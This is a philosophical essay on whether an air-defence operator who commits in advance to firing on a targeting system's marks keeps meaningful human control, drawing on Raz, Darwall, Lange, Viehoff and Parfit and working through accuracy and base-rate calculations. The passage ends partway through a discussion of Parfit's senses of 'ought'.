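# Whether Agreeing in Advance to Follow a Machine Can Count as Meaningful Human Control

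## What does it mean to agree in advance to follow a machine?

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people, and not only machines, substantively govern a system's consequential actions. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. People who use the phrase still disagree about exactly what it requires, but most agree that a person's mere presence is not enough. For example, someone who approves every item a computer shows her without knowing what any of them is has very little control.

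But suppose she approves every item because she studied the computer's record beforehand and decided that this would work out better than judging the items herself. We can call this pre-committed deference, in which a person agrees in advance to act on a system's instructions without checking them independently. The person first considers the system and the task, and commits to doing what the system indicates. Later, when an instruction arrives, she carries it out or lets it through without asking whether it is correct, though she may have spent weeks checking the system beforehand.

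The later act also has to happen because of the earlier agreement. An operator who agreed to follow the machine, forgot that she had, and now clicks "approve" out of boredom is not acting on her agreement, even though her clicks look the same as if she were.

### Where the demand for control came from

Richard Moyes, who runs the British disarmament organisation Article 36, coined "meaningful human control" in 2013. The occasion was a muddle in British policy. Ministers had promised that weapons would always operate under human control, while a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note held that an unmanned aircraft could lawfully fire on the strength of its own sensors, provided its controlling system assessed the legal principles properly. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) asked what the promised control would consist of. A human always sets some parameters of a mission, and that alone,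 the paper insisted, is "clearly not sufficient human control". (A minister offered much the same reassurance that June. Hansard's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013) has him telling Parliament that a person is always involved in setting the parameters when defensive systems run in automatic mode.)

Article 36 went further and asked that the operator and planners have adequate information about the target area, the likely effects, and why a person or machine proposed the object as a target. It also asked that a human start the attack by a positive action, and that those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome. These requirements applied to *individual attacks*, but people soon dropped that restriction when they used the phrase "meaningful human control". In 2014 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) observed that people variously took the phrase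 to mean control over weapon systems, their critical functions, or individual attacks. The choice matters here because someone who agreed beforehand to follow a system has a plausible claim to control over how her side uses it that day, but a much weaker claim to control over any one shot.

The fullest early statement is a briefing paper for diplomats by the political scientist Heather Roff and Moyes. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, derive the requirement from two premises:

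1. Most people consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control whatsoever.
2. A human who simply presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise human control in a substantive sense.

This report calls the latter the button premise. Its wording had changed over the years. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) described someone who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information. A briefing by Article 36 (2015) dropped the qualification about information and asked only for more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs it. Under that wording, pre-committed deference seems to be ruled out. The 2016 wording leaves room for it, because it raises the question of what the person must be clear about and aware of.

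Roff has since complained that people misread the concept. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, written about a decade after the phrase appeared, she argues that the relevant control is "a set of processes and rules", and that demanding that a human push a button at every engagement misses the point. She also reports that Moyes privately called meaningful human control a "political concept", meant to get states to negotiate. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), delegates to the UN expert group on these weapons were still sharply divided in March 2026 over draft text on human judgment and control.

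### Neighbouring arrangements

Pre-committed deference is easy to confuse with other ways of working with a machine, of which taking advice is the most familiar. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) makes the relevant distinction for beliefs. Under what Lange calls AI Preemptionism, the output of a recognised artificial authority replaces the user's own reasons for and against a claim. Under the "total evidence" view, which he prefers, the user weighs the output together with her other reasons. The distinction also applies to actions such as firing a missile. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz built a theory of authority over action on reasons that displace other reasons. Suppose something about a radar track looks odd. A person taking advice weighs the oddity along with the machine's output, while a person who has pre-committed disregards the oddity unless her agreement makes an exception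 for oddities of that sort.

Automation bias is harder to distinguish from an advance agreement to follow a machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. People develop this bias without agreeing to it. Under the passage of the EU's AI Act that *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses, human overseers should remain aware of a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. An operator who has agreed in advance to follow a system does rely on it automatically, but she does so knowingly and on purpose. Whether she *over*-relies depends on how good the system is.

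So the difference lies in the history of the act, which an observer watching her hands could not see. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. The systems that best justify an agreement are therefore the ones people would be most prone to follow without one. The same paper warns that the pace of an automated battlefield could lead officers to delegate decisions to decision-support systems, which recommend actions for a person to approve, even when the officers know that such systems introduce errors. Some of those delegations would be considered agreements, but others would probably be automation bias formally recorded as agreement.

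When a person holds a veto, the weapon fires unless she intervenes. Her job is to look for reasons to intervene, which is what she agrees not to do under pre-committed deference. A supervisor can have a veto and still pre-commit to letting the system act, if she has an off switch but has promised not to use it. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) discusses the C-RAM, a gun system that the United States first deployed in Iraq in 2005 to shoot down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. According to a US Army publication, the operator certifies each target. Peter W. Singer, a writer on robotic warfare, thinks the operator has only a veto, with half a second to use it and little willingness to challenge the machine.

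With full automation, nobody acts at the later moment. Sensor-fused munitions, which Article 36 uses as a test case, come close to this. A commander positions a search area shortly before launch, and the weapon then strikes the first object in the area that matches a stored profile, such as the heat signature of a combat vehicle's engine. The human contribution is over by the time the sensors select a target. Pre-committed deference adds a human act after that point, but the value of that act is not obvious. If the operator fires whenever the system signals her to, connecting the system directly to the trigger would produce the same shots.

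### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers usually sort such arrangements by the person's position relative to "the loop", the cycle from finding a target to attacking it. In the standard scheme, as Human Rights Watch gives it, a weapon with a human *in* the loop delivers force only on a human command. A weapon with a human *on* the loop selects and attacks targets under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A weapon with the human *out of* the loop, or *off* it, operates without human input. Human Rights Watch adds that when supervision from "on" the loop becomes too limited, the weapon is in effect an out-of-the-loop one.

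An operator who has agreed in advance to follow the machine is hard to classify in this scheme. On the Human Rights Watch definition she is in the loop, because the weapon fires only on her command. But the Pentagon's definitions, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) presents them, reserve "in the loop" for weapons that engage only targets "selected by a human operator". Here the computer selected the target, unless pressing a button on request counts as selecting. The same conduct therefore puts her in the loop on one definition and arguably not on the other. Meanwhile, the supervisor of an automatic gun, who is only on the loop, may exercise more judgment from minute to minute than she does. Roff calls the loop "an unhelpful conceptual construct", which seems right for this case. American policy does not rely on it much either. The Congressional Research Service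 (2026) explains in a companion note that the required "human judgment over the use of force" does not mean a human in the loop.

A newer term, "human-over-the-loop", covers people who set a system's goals and limits before it acts. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) develops a version of the idea for AI agents, systems that pursue goals through many steps with little supervision. In its example, the leader of a research group has an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour. She writes down rules, values and conditions for referring matters back to her, and inspects the logs afterwards. An operator who agrees in advance to defer to a machine also contributes mostly before the action, but that agreement binds the operator rather than the machine.

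### An operator and six hours

Suppose an air-defence operator uses a system that tracks aircraft and missiles and marks some of them as hostile. Her commander orders her, for the next six hours, to fire at whatever the system marks as hostile without first making her own assessment. She knows that the system is right in 98% of cases and that she is right in 94% when working alone. She could object, but she thinks the order is sensible and accepts it. Two hours later, the system marks an object as hostile, and she fires at it.

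Agreeing in advance to follow a machine is close to existing practice. According to Human Rights Watch, Israel's Iron Dome sends an operator a recommended response a split second after detecting a rocket, and she must decide immediately whether to give the command to fire. The hypothetical operator differs only in that she decides earlier and for the whole shift.

If both percentages are correct, the system makes 20 mistakes over 1,000 tracks and the operator would make 60, so following the system avoids 40 mistakes on balance. That net figure is the same whether she would have erred on all 20 of the tracks that the system gets wrong or on none of them. In the first case, deferring removes 40 mistakes and adds none. In the second, it removes 60 and adds 20 that she would never have made, so different people get hurt. A missile left unmarked and a friendly aircraft marked hostile also count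 equally as mistakes in these percentages, but under her order only the false mark leads to a wrongful shot. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) cites such a case from the early phases of the Iraq War in 2003, when the American Patriot air-defence system wrongly engaged two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots.

The operator knowingly chose the arrangement, and it should lead to fewer mistakes than her own judgment would. But at the moment of firing, she presses the button when the computer indicates, which is what the button premise seems to rule out.

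Horowitz and Scharre imagine a similar person, who sits in a room and presses a button to fire a weapon each time a light bulb comes on. They think this is far from meaningful control. They contrast this person with a fighter pilot who attacks an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot also depends entirely on sensors and computers to show what is there, but combines that information with other knowledge of the weapon, the possible targets and the situation to judge whether this particular engagement is lawful and appropriate.

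The operator's case differs from both. She knows far more than the person with the light bulb, including what the light stands for and how often it is wrong. She has made an informed, conscious decision about the use of a weapon, which is the first thing Horowitz and Scharre ask for. But unlike the pilot, who decides about a single engagement, she decided about six hours of firing.

Whether the operator has "cognitive clarity or awareness" depends on what she must be aware of. She has it if awareness of the system and the general situation is enough, but she lacks it by design if she must be aware of the particular target. Roff and Moyes offer support for both readings. Their general elements of control are predictable, reliable and transparent technology; a user with accurate information about the aim, the technology and the context; timely human action with the potential to intervene; and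 accountability. An operator could come close to satisfying that list before the first mark appears on her screen. But in the same paper they also call for human legal judgment on each individual attack, which seems to rule out a standing order to fire for six hours.

### How such agreements vary

An operator's commitment depends on the terms of the agreement, most obviously its scope. The agreement might cover every mark, only missiles, or only tracks in one sector. Sensors rely on proxies such as heat, and Article 36 points out that a tractor, a lorry or a school bus could match the heat profile of a military vehicle. An order to fire at all hostile marks therefore commits the operator to much less over empty sea than beside a civilian airport.

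Duration matters partly because a commander's knowledge becomes outdated. Article 36 argues that a commander can be expected to know what else is at risk in an area when it is small and fixed and the time is short. Roff and Moyes say a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a new human order, but they concede that nobody has settled how long one attack may last. A salvo of a few minutes might count as one attack, but a six-hour period with unrelated aircraft coming and going hardly could.

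Agreements also differ in how easily the person can revoke them. Horowitz and Scharre report that at least 30 countries have supervised defensive systems that operators can switch off when the context changes. They also note that control has never strictly required a way to call off an attack, since nobody can recall a stone from a sling. A person carrying out an agreement to follow a machine, however, could still stop. But to know when to stop, she has to keep watching, and the agreement was supposed to relieve her of some of that work.

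A related difficulty is that checking for exceptions can undo the agreement. Lange would have a user withhold or revisit deference when a question falls outside the system's validated domain, when evidence points to systematic bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. For the operator, these might be an unfamiliar type of aircraft, a run of false marks, a second radar that shows something else, and a telephone call about an airliner off its course. Each would be a defeater, a sign that she should not follow an otherwise trustworthy instruction in this case. But if she must ask at every mark whether she knows something that the system missed, she is again checking its instructions and treating them as advice.

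It also matters who made the agreement. It could be the operator, her commander, a ministry, or a manufacturer who chose a default setting. Roff argues in *Magnifying human confusion* that the real difficulty with autonomous weapons is what authority people in a chain of command may permissibly delegate, and that question applies here too. In the invented case, the commander wrote the terms, the operator accepted them, and nobody asked the people aboard the aircraft on her screen. If the operator had been unable to refuse, she would not really have agreed, and whatever control there was would lie with the commander.

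## When does an instruction bind someone who has not checked it?

An air-defence operator sees the system mark an object as hostile. She has looked at the same track and thinks the object is harmless, but she agreed in advance to follow the system, and that agreement commits her to firing. If the mark is only one more piece of information, she can weigh it against her doubts and perhaps hold fire. The mark binds her only if it gives her a reason to fire that still stands when she disagrees with it.

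Joseph Raz gave the most influential account of how an instruction could bind someone who has not checked it. In *The Problem of Authority*, he considers what might justify someone in subjecting her will to another's. His answer is the "service conception", on which an authority earns obedience by helping the people under it do what they already had reason to do. Raz mostly had governments in mind, but he meant the account to apply generally, and it suits someone who obeys because obeying works better.

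### Raz's account

The account starts from the *dependence thesis*, which *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride, 2011) quotes. It holds that an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs and that bear on what they are doing. The operator already has reason to stop incoming missiles and to spare airliners. A mark can serve her if it reflects those reasons, but not if it reflects the manufacturer's interest in selling more missiles.

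The *normal justification thesis* compares two ways of acting on those reasons. The operator can accept the system's marks as binding and try to follow them, or she can try to follow the reasons directly. If she is likely to comply better with the reasons by accepting the marks, the system meets the normal test for having authority over her. (Raz says the test is not strictly necessary or sufficient, though McBride and most of the debate treat it as sufficient.) The test compares the two policies overall, so the system can pass it even if the operator knows she would have done better alone on some tracks.

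The *pre-emption thesis* concerns what she should do with a mark once it arrives. Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right to …*, explains that an authority's instruction replaces some of the existing reasons rather than adding to them. Star and Delmas (2011), in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, give the example of a driver on a highway. The posted limit gives her a reason to keep below that speed and a reason not to work out the fastest safe speed for herself, and she does better in the long run by relying on the limit.

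Quigley (2023), in *Against Deference to Authority*, divides such a reason into an ordinary reason to do as directed and an *exclusionary reason*, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Quigley adds that an exclusionary reason does not stop people from thinking about the reasons it excludes. So the operator may notice that a track looks odd, wonder about it, and write it in the log, but she may not hold fire because of it.

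A mark should replace her reasons rather than be weighed alongside them, partly because the system has already used the object's speed, height and heading to produce the mark. If she adds her own reading of the speed and height, she counts the same evidence twice.

Raz's *independence condition* also limits this kind of obedience to matters where getting the decision right is more important than deciding for oneself. A friend who is excellent at predicting happy marriages does not get to choose whom one marries. Raz had machines in mind too. Viehoff (2025), in *Authority and Control*, quotes him on the importance of not having one's decisions made "by agents, automata, or superiors". The operator probably has no great personal stake in classifying tracks herself. Many opponents of autonomous weapons think that a human should decide whom to kill even if a machine would decide better, but they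 are concerned about the people who might die, whereas Raz's condition protects the person who obeys.

An authority can pass all these tests and still make mistakes. Quigley quotes Raz's view that people should follow a legitimate authority's directive even when it is mistaken. If a mistake always cancelled the directive, people would have to check each directive before obeying it, and the authority would save them no work.

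In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz distinguishes clear mistakes from great ones. When someone adds up a long column of numbers and exactly one of them has a decimal fraction, a whole-number total is clearly wrong, though perhaps only by a little. But a total could also be out by thousands without anyone noticing until they redid the sum. Raz takes no position on whether people are bound by a directive that is clearly mistaken. He points out that an authority could still do its job if they weren't, because people can spot a clear mistake without repeating the authority's reasoning.

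The operator would see a clear mistake if the system marked a parked aircraft on her own runway as an incoming missile. If it marked an airliner as a bomber, the mistake would be far greater, but she might not be able to tell from her screen. An exception for clear mistakes therefore protects the parked aircraft but might not protect the airliner.

### When the operator and the system disagree

The system is right in 98% of cases and the operator in 94%. To see what her disagreement is worth, assume that they make their errors independently, that half of all tracks are hostile, and that each gives a plain yes or no and is equally accurate on hostile and harmless tracks. Over 10,000 tracks, we should then expect this:

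| | Operator right | Operator wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 9,212 | 588 |
| System wrong | 188 | 12 |

The operator and the system disagree on 776 tracks, and the system is right on 588 of them, about 76%. (The probability that only the system is right is 0.98 × 0.06 = 0.0588, and the probability that only the operator is right is 0.02 × 0.94 = 0.0188.) So when the operator thinks the system is wrong, she is usually wrong herself. If she overrides it on every disagreement, she corrects 188 mistakes and adds 588. Accuracy then falls from the system's 98% to 94%, the same as if she worked alone.

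The assumption of independent errors is doubtful, because the operator and the system use much the same radar data. But dropping it could lower the 76% only to 75%. The share would be 75% if the two never erred on the same track, because they would then disagree on 800 tracks and the system would be right on 600 of them. Any overlap between their errors raises that share. If the operator erred on every track that the system got wrong, the system would be right in every disagreement.

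Overriding only some of the time doesn't help unless she picks the right times. If she overrides a quarter of the disagreements at random, her accuracy drops to 97%. To gain anything, she must be right in more than half of her overrides, but she is right in only 24% of disagreements overall.

This is a fairly good argument for firing when the mark appears, and it shows how Raz can say she should act against her own judgment of the case. Her judgment may be quite good, but the system's is better, and she can't tell from her own conviction when she is right to disagree with it.

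### Where the advantage runs out

The argument treats all disagreements alike, but some come with signs that the system is wrong. In an average disagreement, the odds are about 3.1 to 1 that the system is right. If a sign multiplies the odds of system error by more than 3.1, overriding is the better choice.

For example, suppose a second radar contradicts the system on 40% of the tracks that the system gets wrong and on 5% of those it gets right, regardless of what the operator thinks. A contradiction is then eight times as common when the system is wrong. Among the 776 tracks on which she and the system disagree, the radar would contradict about 75 of the system's mistakes and about 29 of its correct answers. If she overrides the system on those tracks and defers on all the others, her accuracy rises to about 98.5%, which is better than following the system every time.

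Raz can accept this result, because the normal justification thesis favours whichever policy complies best with the reasons that apply. Here, following the system unless you and the second radar both disagree with it complies better than always following it. The thesis does not support a promise to ignore every sign of trouble.

A more serious limit is that hostile tracks may be rare. Suppose only one track in 100 is hostile, and the operator and the system are each as accurate as before on both kinds of track. Out of 10,000 tracks, the system correctly marks 98 hostile ones and wrongly marks 198 harmless ones. Two-thirds of its marks are now wrong, although it is still right about 98% of all tracks. When the system marks a track as hostile and the operator thinks it harmless, the system is right in about 6 cases out of 192, or 3%, so she should trust her doubts nearly every time. She can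 judge very little from a system's overall accuracy about whether to fire on its marks unless she also knows how common hostile tracks are.

So far, a wrongful shot and a missed missile have also counted as equally bad. In the earlier case where half the tracks are hostile, an object has a 76% chance of being hostile when the system marks it as hostile and the operator disagrees. If a wrongful shot is ten times as bad as failing to fire at a hostile object, holding fire has an expected loss of about 0.76, while firing has an expected loss of about 2.4, which is the 24% chance of a mistake multiplied by ten. The operator should therefore hold fire, and the same is true whenever a wrongful shot is more than about 3.1 times as bad.

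Suppose a missed hostile object counts as 1 unit of harm and a wrongful shot as 10. Over 10,000 tracks, an operator who always follows the system makes 100 wrongful shots and misses 100 hostile objects, for a total of 1,100 units. If she fires only when she and the system both classify the object as hostile, she makes 6 wrongful shots and misses 394 hostile objects, for a total of 454. She is less accurate (96% instead of 98%) but does less than half as much harm. If the missiles would hit a crowded city, however, missing one might be much worse than a wrongful shot, and then she might have reason to fire when either she or the system classifies the object as hostile.

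Raz's thesis is about complying with reasons, and accuracy is only a rough measure of such compliance. If an operator knows only that the system is right more often than she is, she does not know whether obeying it would help her comply better with her reasons.

### Obeying the system or giving it weight

Himma thinks that people can often get the benefits of another party's better knowledge without obeying that party. In his example, a doctor who knows more than he does about his health advises him to eat more fruit and vegetables. He has a strong reason to take the advice seriously, but if he accepts the doctor's judgment as pre-emptive, he gives up the freedom to act on his own assessment, and nobody cares more about his interests than he does. Himma proposes as a general principle that if someone can secure the advantages of following another's directives by giving them great weight,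 without losing her autonomy, prudence favours doing so over letting them pre-empt her judgment.

He allows exceptions. Pre-emption might be prudent if the other party were infallible and always sincere, or if the follower could not judge the matter at all. It might also be prudent when the gap in knowledge is so large that second-guessing would probably lead to disaster. He thinks situations of both kinds are common, and that how often people can competently second-guess an authority is an empirical question.

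For the operator, weighing and obeying differ less than Himma's contrast suggests. If hostile and harmless tracks are equally common, a hostile mark from a system that is right 98% of the time makes the odds 49 to 1 that the object is hostile. If she judges the object harmless, those odds fall by a factor of about 16, to about 3.1 to 1. So if only accuracy matters, an operator who weighs the evidence perfectly fires at exactly the same objects as one who always follows the system. Their decisions differ only when there is other evidence, such as the second radar or news that hostile aircraft are rare today, because the weigher adjusts and the follower doesn't unless her agreement provides for it.

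Someone who weighs the evidence perfectly never does worse than someone who obeys, so the case for obeying depends on people weighing it badly, for example because a strange-looking track on the screen impresses them more than a percentage in a test report. Himma's defence of autonomy is also weaker here than in his own example, where he was deciding what to eat and could reasonably value having the last word. The operator's freedom to decide for herself seems much less important than the lives of the people in the aircraft.

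In a later article, *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, Himma (2024) goes further and argues that nobody ever needs exclusionary reasons. The article discusses Raz's story about Ann, who receives a complicated investment offer that expires at midnight. Exhausted after a long and upsetting day, she turns it down because she doesn't trust her judgment that night, not because she thinks the reasons against it are stronger. Raz takes this to be a reason not to act on the merits of the offer. Himma replies that the balance of ordinary reasons can explain her decision equally well. For example, tiredness makes a bad choice more likely, and Ann might think a bad investment worse than a missed one.

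The same argument applies to the operator. "The system is right more often than I am" can be a weighty but ordinary reason to follow it. If Himma is correct, the operator never stops deciding on the balance of reasons, and her agreement is a reminder of how that balance usually comes out. This makes her deference look more like judgment, but it also means she has to stay ready for the case in which the balance comes out differently, which is the work she hoped the agreement would spare her.

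Quigley raises a related difficulty. On Raz's account, an authority can bind one person but not another, or bind the same person on some subjects but not others. In Raz's example, a pharmacologist need not defer to the law about which drugs are safe to take, although she should defer to it on other subjects. Similarly, an operator who spent ten years flying one type of aircraft might be more reliable than the system about that type, in which case its marks on those aircraft wouldn't bind her.

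But people who are not experts can also know something decisive about a single case. Quigley calls this accidental expertise. He imagines a government that sensibly divides its territory into districts during a pandemic and restricts travel between them. One resident lives a few streets from a relative who is ill and suffering, but across a district boundary. He is no expert on epidemics, but he can see that he should cross it. He could not have listed this exception in advance. And if he has to think about whether the rule covers his case, he is doing the deliberation that exclusionary reasons are supposed to rule out.

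Quigley replaces exclusionary reasons with a habit of obedience. A habit works automatically until a "red light" interrupts it and the person starts to think. The operator could train herself to fire when a mark appears, and train equally hard to stop when she hears certain alarms. This seems closer to how people act when they have only seconds, and it doesn't require her to ask at every mark whether she knows something the system missed. But Quigley accepts that a habit blinds people to some reasons they would have noticed on reflection. A trained habit of following a machine also looks very much like automation bias, except that the operator chose what would interrupt it.

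### An expert with no right to command

The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that someone can pass Raz's test, the normal justification thesis, and still have no authority. In his example, as McBride presents it, Darwall has good reasons to save for retirement, and a financial expert knows much better than he does how to invest. He would do best to simply follow her directives, so she passes the test. But it seems obvious that she has no right to order him to buy anything, and that he wrongs nobody if he ignores her. This is especially awkward for Raz, who writes that an authority appeals to a duty to obey.

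Craig (2009), in *Raz and His Critics*, uses the distinction between being *in* authority and being *an* authority. Someone in authority holds a position that entitles her to decide what others do. Someone who is an authority on a subject deserves to be believed about it. The operator's commander is in authority, while the tracking system is at most an authority on tracks.

Darwall's explanation is that authority involves accountability. As Star and Delmas report his view, a directive can pre-empt someone's reasons only if the person who gives it has the standing to hold her responsible for ignoring it. If the operator holds fire against orders, she has to answer to her commander. She doesn't owe the tracking system an explanation. On Darwall's view, then, whatever binds her to fire comes from the commander's order, and the marks only determine what the order requires from minute to minute.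 Star and Delmas side with Raz on what they consider Darwall's best criticism. (Whether a machine can hold authority at all is a further dispute; Himma (2024), in *The Nature of Authority*, reserves authoritative instructions for personal beings.)

Raz agrees that the financial expert has no practical authority over Darwall, but he denies that she passes his test. Suppose she tells Darwall that if he is to invest in a pension fund, he should choose a particular one. She is an expert, so he should believe her. Once he does, he knows which fund to choose just as well as she does. He no longer needs to treat her instruction as binding, since he can act on his own belief. McBride calls this condition knowledge-symmetry: when the instruction itself brings the follower up to the expert's level on the matter, the follower has nothing left to gain by obeying. (McBride thinks this works only if the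 follower can know that the expert knows better, a condition that Placani (2021) doubts people can feasibly meet.)

Raz's reply changes how we describe the operator's case. When the system marks an object as hostile, she can come to believe that it is hostile because she knows the system's record is reliable. If she does, she is as well informed as the system about whether the object is hostile, at least in the sense that matters here, and the system has no practical authority over her. She fires because she believes this object is hostile, which sounds better than pressing a button because a computer indicated that she should.

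But the expert's advice was conditional. It did not cover whether Darwall should invest in a pension fund at all, and McBride notes that the expert would need a very broad range of knowledge to advise her on that. Likewise, a mark can show the operator that an object is hostile without showing whether she should fire at it. The wreckage might fall on a town, or the aircraft might be turning back. Unless someone designed the system to take such facts into account, its marks don't depend on them, so under the dependence thesis the marks shouldn't replace her judgment about those facts. The commander settles whether to fire by ordering her to fire at everything marked. That order needs its own justification, which the system's accuracy doesn't provide.

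Raz makes an exception for instructions that coordinate people. If a legislator directs everyone to drive on the left, the directive helps to create a reason to do so that wasn't there before. An air-defence network might do something similar when it assigns each incoming missile to one of three batteries. There may be no right answer about which battery should fire until the network assigns one. After that, a crew that relies on its own judgment might waste a missile on a target that another crew is already engaging. So Raz's account gives more support to obeying a system that assigns targets than to obeying one that only identifies them.

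### Letting the system settle what she believes

If Raz's reply is right, much depends on whether the operator should believe the mark when she also has her own impression of the track. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski, who extended Raz's ideas to belief, holds that an authority's judgment should pre-empt one's own reasoning about what is true. The same track-record argument given above for following the system supports this view. If someone else is reliably better at finding the truth, mixing their verdict with one's own reasons can only reduce one's accuracy towards what it would be without their help.

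Lange rejects this argument for AI, although he finds it appealing because some narrow systems are very accurate and don't get tired. He thinks the standard objections to Zagzebski's view are stronger when the authority is a machine. Any authority can overlook something the user knows, but when an AI has a good record, the user may assume it has already taken her information into account. For example, the operator might suppose that the system has the airline timetable when nobody gave it one.

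Lange also points out that AI systems give few signs when they are wrong. They don't hesitate or express self-doubt as a human lookout might. They can also shape what their users see. An operator whose screen shows only a picture the system has put together will have trouble finding evidence against it. Finally, someone who drops her own reasons and receives only an output has nothing to put in their place. Lange describes a doctor who defers to a diagnosis without knowing which features the AI relied on, and ends up dependent on it without understanding the case.

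He therefore prefers the total-evidence view, and expects it to help people keep their skills by making them weigh the output alongside their other reasons. He also thinks the view gives a reason for human control that doesn't depend on moral or political values, because someone has to be there to notice when the AI is outside its domain or has missed something. By his standards, few current systems qualify as authorities, though some narrow medical-imaging systems come close if they have had rigorous clinical validation.

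However, Lange's final rule is closer to Zagzebski's view than he suggests. The user defers whenever none of his four exceptions applies, and the operator could write the same rule into her agreement. The exception for disagreement from a comparably reliable authority is also hard to apply to her, because it is unclear whether an operator who is right 94% of the time is comparably reliable to a system that is right 98% of the time. If she is, the exception covers all 776 disagreements, and if she then follows her own judgment in them, she is right only 94% of the time. If she isn't, her disagreement alone gives her no reason to hold back from deferring.

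The total-evidence view seems to describe ideal reasoning correctly. The 3.1 to 1 odds came from combining the mark with the operator's own judgment, and the warning signs and the rarity of hostile tracks belong in the same calculation. But it doesn't follow that a person with a few seconds to decide should try to do the calculation herself.

### Who has control when someone obeys

So far the question has been whether the operator is justified in following the system. Viehoff's July 2025 draft paper bears on whether she has control when she follows it. He explains authority as a tool for controlling what other people do by mere say-so. For example, a head chef can tell her sous-chef to poach the fish instead of frying it, without having to threaten, bribe or persuade him, or watch to make sure he does it. Viehoff thinks this is why people want authority.

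He also states what control over another's action requires:

1. The instruction represents some action as the thing to do.
2. The other person does it, and would still have done it under a range of different circumstances, for instance if he had felt like doing something else.
3. The instruction explains why he so reliably does it.

Viehoff writes about people, such as chefs, coaches and parents, but the operator's relation to the tracking system seems to fit the conditions too. Given her commander's order, a hostile mark on an object means that she is to fire at it. She fires, and she would have fired even if the object had looked harmless to her. The marks explain why her shots follow them so reliably. On this view, the system controls her shots, and its control increases the more faithfully she keeps her agreement.

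In one of Viehoff's examples, a woman paralysed by ALS directs a helper who moves things for her. The helper may have excellent reasons to do as she asks, and he may have thought carefully before taking on the role, but the point of the arrangement is that *she* controls her surroundings through him. An operator who has agreed in advance to follow a machine is in the helper's position.

Viehoff thinks an infant princess can have authority over an old servant even though she has no idea what it is to impose a duty on someone. His view offers a possible reply to the objection that a tracking system doesn't understand that it is directing anybody. The comparison is imperfect, because the princess expects the servant to do what she tells him and a tracking system presumably doesn't. But if control passes from the servant to the princess, it isn't because she understands the situation better than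 he does.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use Raz to show that pre-committed deference preserves human control. Raz's theses can show that the operator has good reason to follow the system. But if Viehoff is right about what authority is, this means only that she has good reason to let the system control her shots, not that she keeps control of them.

The commander still has some control, because his order also meets Viehoff's conditions. It represents firing on the system's marks for six hours as the thing to do, and she does it because he ordered it. So a human controls the policy, but the system controls which objects she fires at.

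An operator who can revoke her agreement also keeps the choice to stop following the machine. Viehoff describes a footballer in a league where the result matters little, who can play as a brilliant individualist or as a cog in the machine. As long as he plays as a cog, the coach's directives settle what he does, even when he rightly thinks that he would help the team more by attacking. He can stop playing that way, but Viehoff adds that if he does so whenever it suits him, the coach no longer has the control that makes him a useful cog. Similarly, if the operator revokes her agreement every time a mark looks odd to her, she returns to 94%.

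Viehoff says that an investor need not let a financial adviser control his choices, because nothing requires him to maximise his returns. He might prefer to own a few shares in his favourite football club. The operator is less free, because she can't set aside the safety of the people in an airliner or a city in the same way. If following the system protects them better, she may be required to keep following it, and a stronger case for deference leaves her less freedom to take back control.

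## Must the system be reliable, or must there be good evidence that it is?

The operator's case for following the system has been that it is right on 98% of tracks and she is right on 94%. She also knew both figures, but accuracy and evidence of accuracy don't always occur together. A system could be right 98% of the time although nobody has ever tested it, and another could pass every test and then do badly in use. We need to know whether her agreement depends on the system's reliability or on the evidence for it, and whether the answer is the same for justification as for control.

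### Three senses of "ought"

The philosopher Derek Parfit drew the relevant distinction in *On What Matters* (2011). He thought that people who act without knowing all the facts can act wrongly in several senses. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* quotes his definitions, which all build on an ordinary sense of "wrong":

- An act is wrong in the *fact-relative* sense if someone who knew every morally relevant fact would be acting wrongly, in the ordinary sense, by doing it.
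- It is wrong in the *belief-relative* sense if doing it would be ordinarily wrong supposing that the person's own beliefs about those facts were correct.
- It is wrong in the *evidence-relative* sense if doing it would be ordinarily wrong for someone who believed whatever the evidence decisively supports, and who was right to believe it because things really were that way.

"Ought" can likewise be relative to the facts, to the evidence, or to the agent's own beliefs. *Parfit on Moral Concepts* (2011), a blog summary of the chapter, describes a series of doctors Parfit uses to illustrate these senses. One doctor gives a treatment that is almost certain to save the patient, as he justifiably believes, but it kills her. He acted wrongly relative to the facts and rightly relative to the evidence. Another doctor gives a treatment that is almost certain to kill the patient. He believes without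 justification that it will save her, and it does. He acted rightly relative to the facts and to his own beliefs, but wrongly relative to the evidence.

Parfit also discusses 100 miners who are all in one of two shafts, with floodwater coming. The rescuers can block only one shaft, and the miners are equally likely to be in either. All 100 live if the rescuers block the right shaft and drown if they block the wrong one. If the rescuers block neither, the water partly fills both and 10 die. Blocking a shaft at random therefore leads to 50 deaths on average, compared with 10 for blocking neither. In the evidence-relative sense the rescuers ought to block neither, even though they know that this is not what they ought to do in the fact-relative sense.

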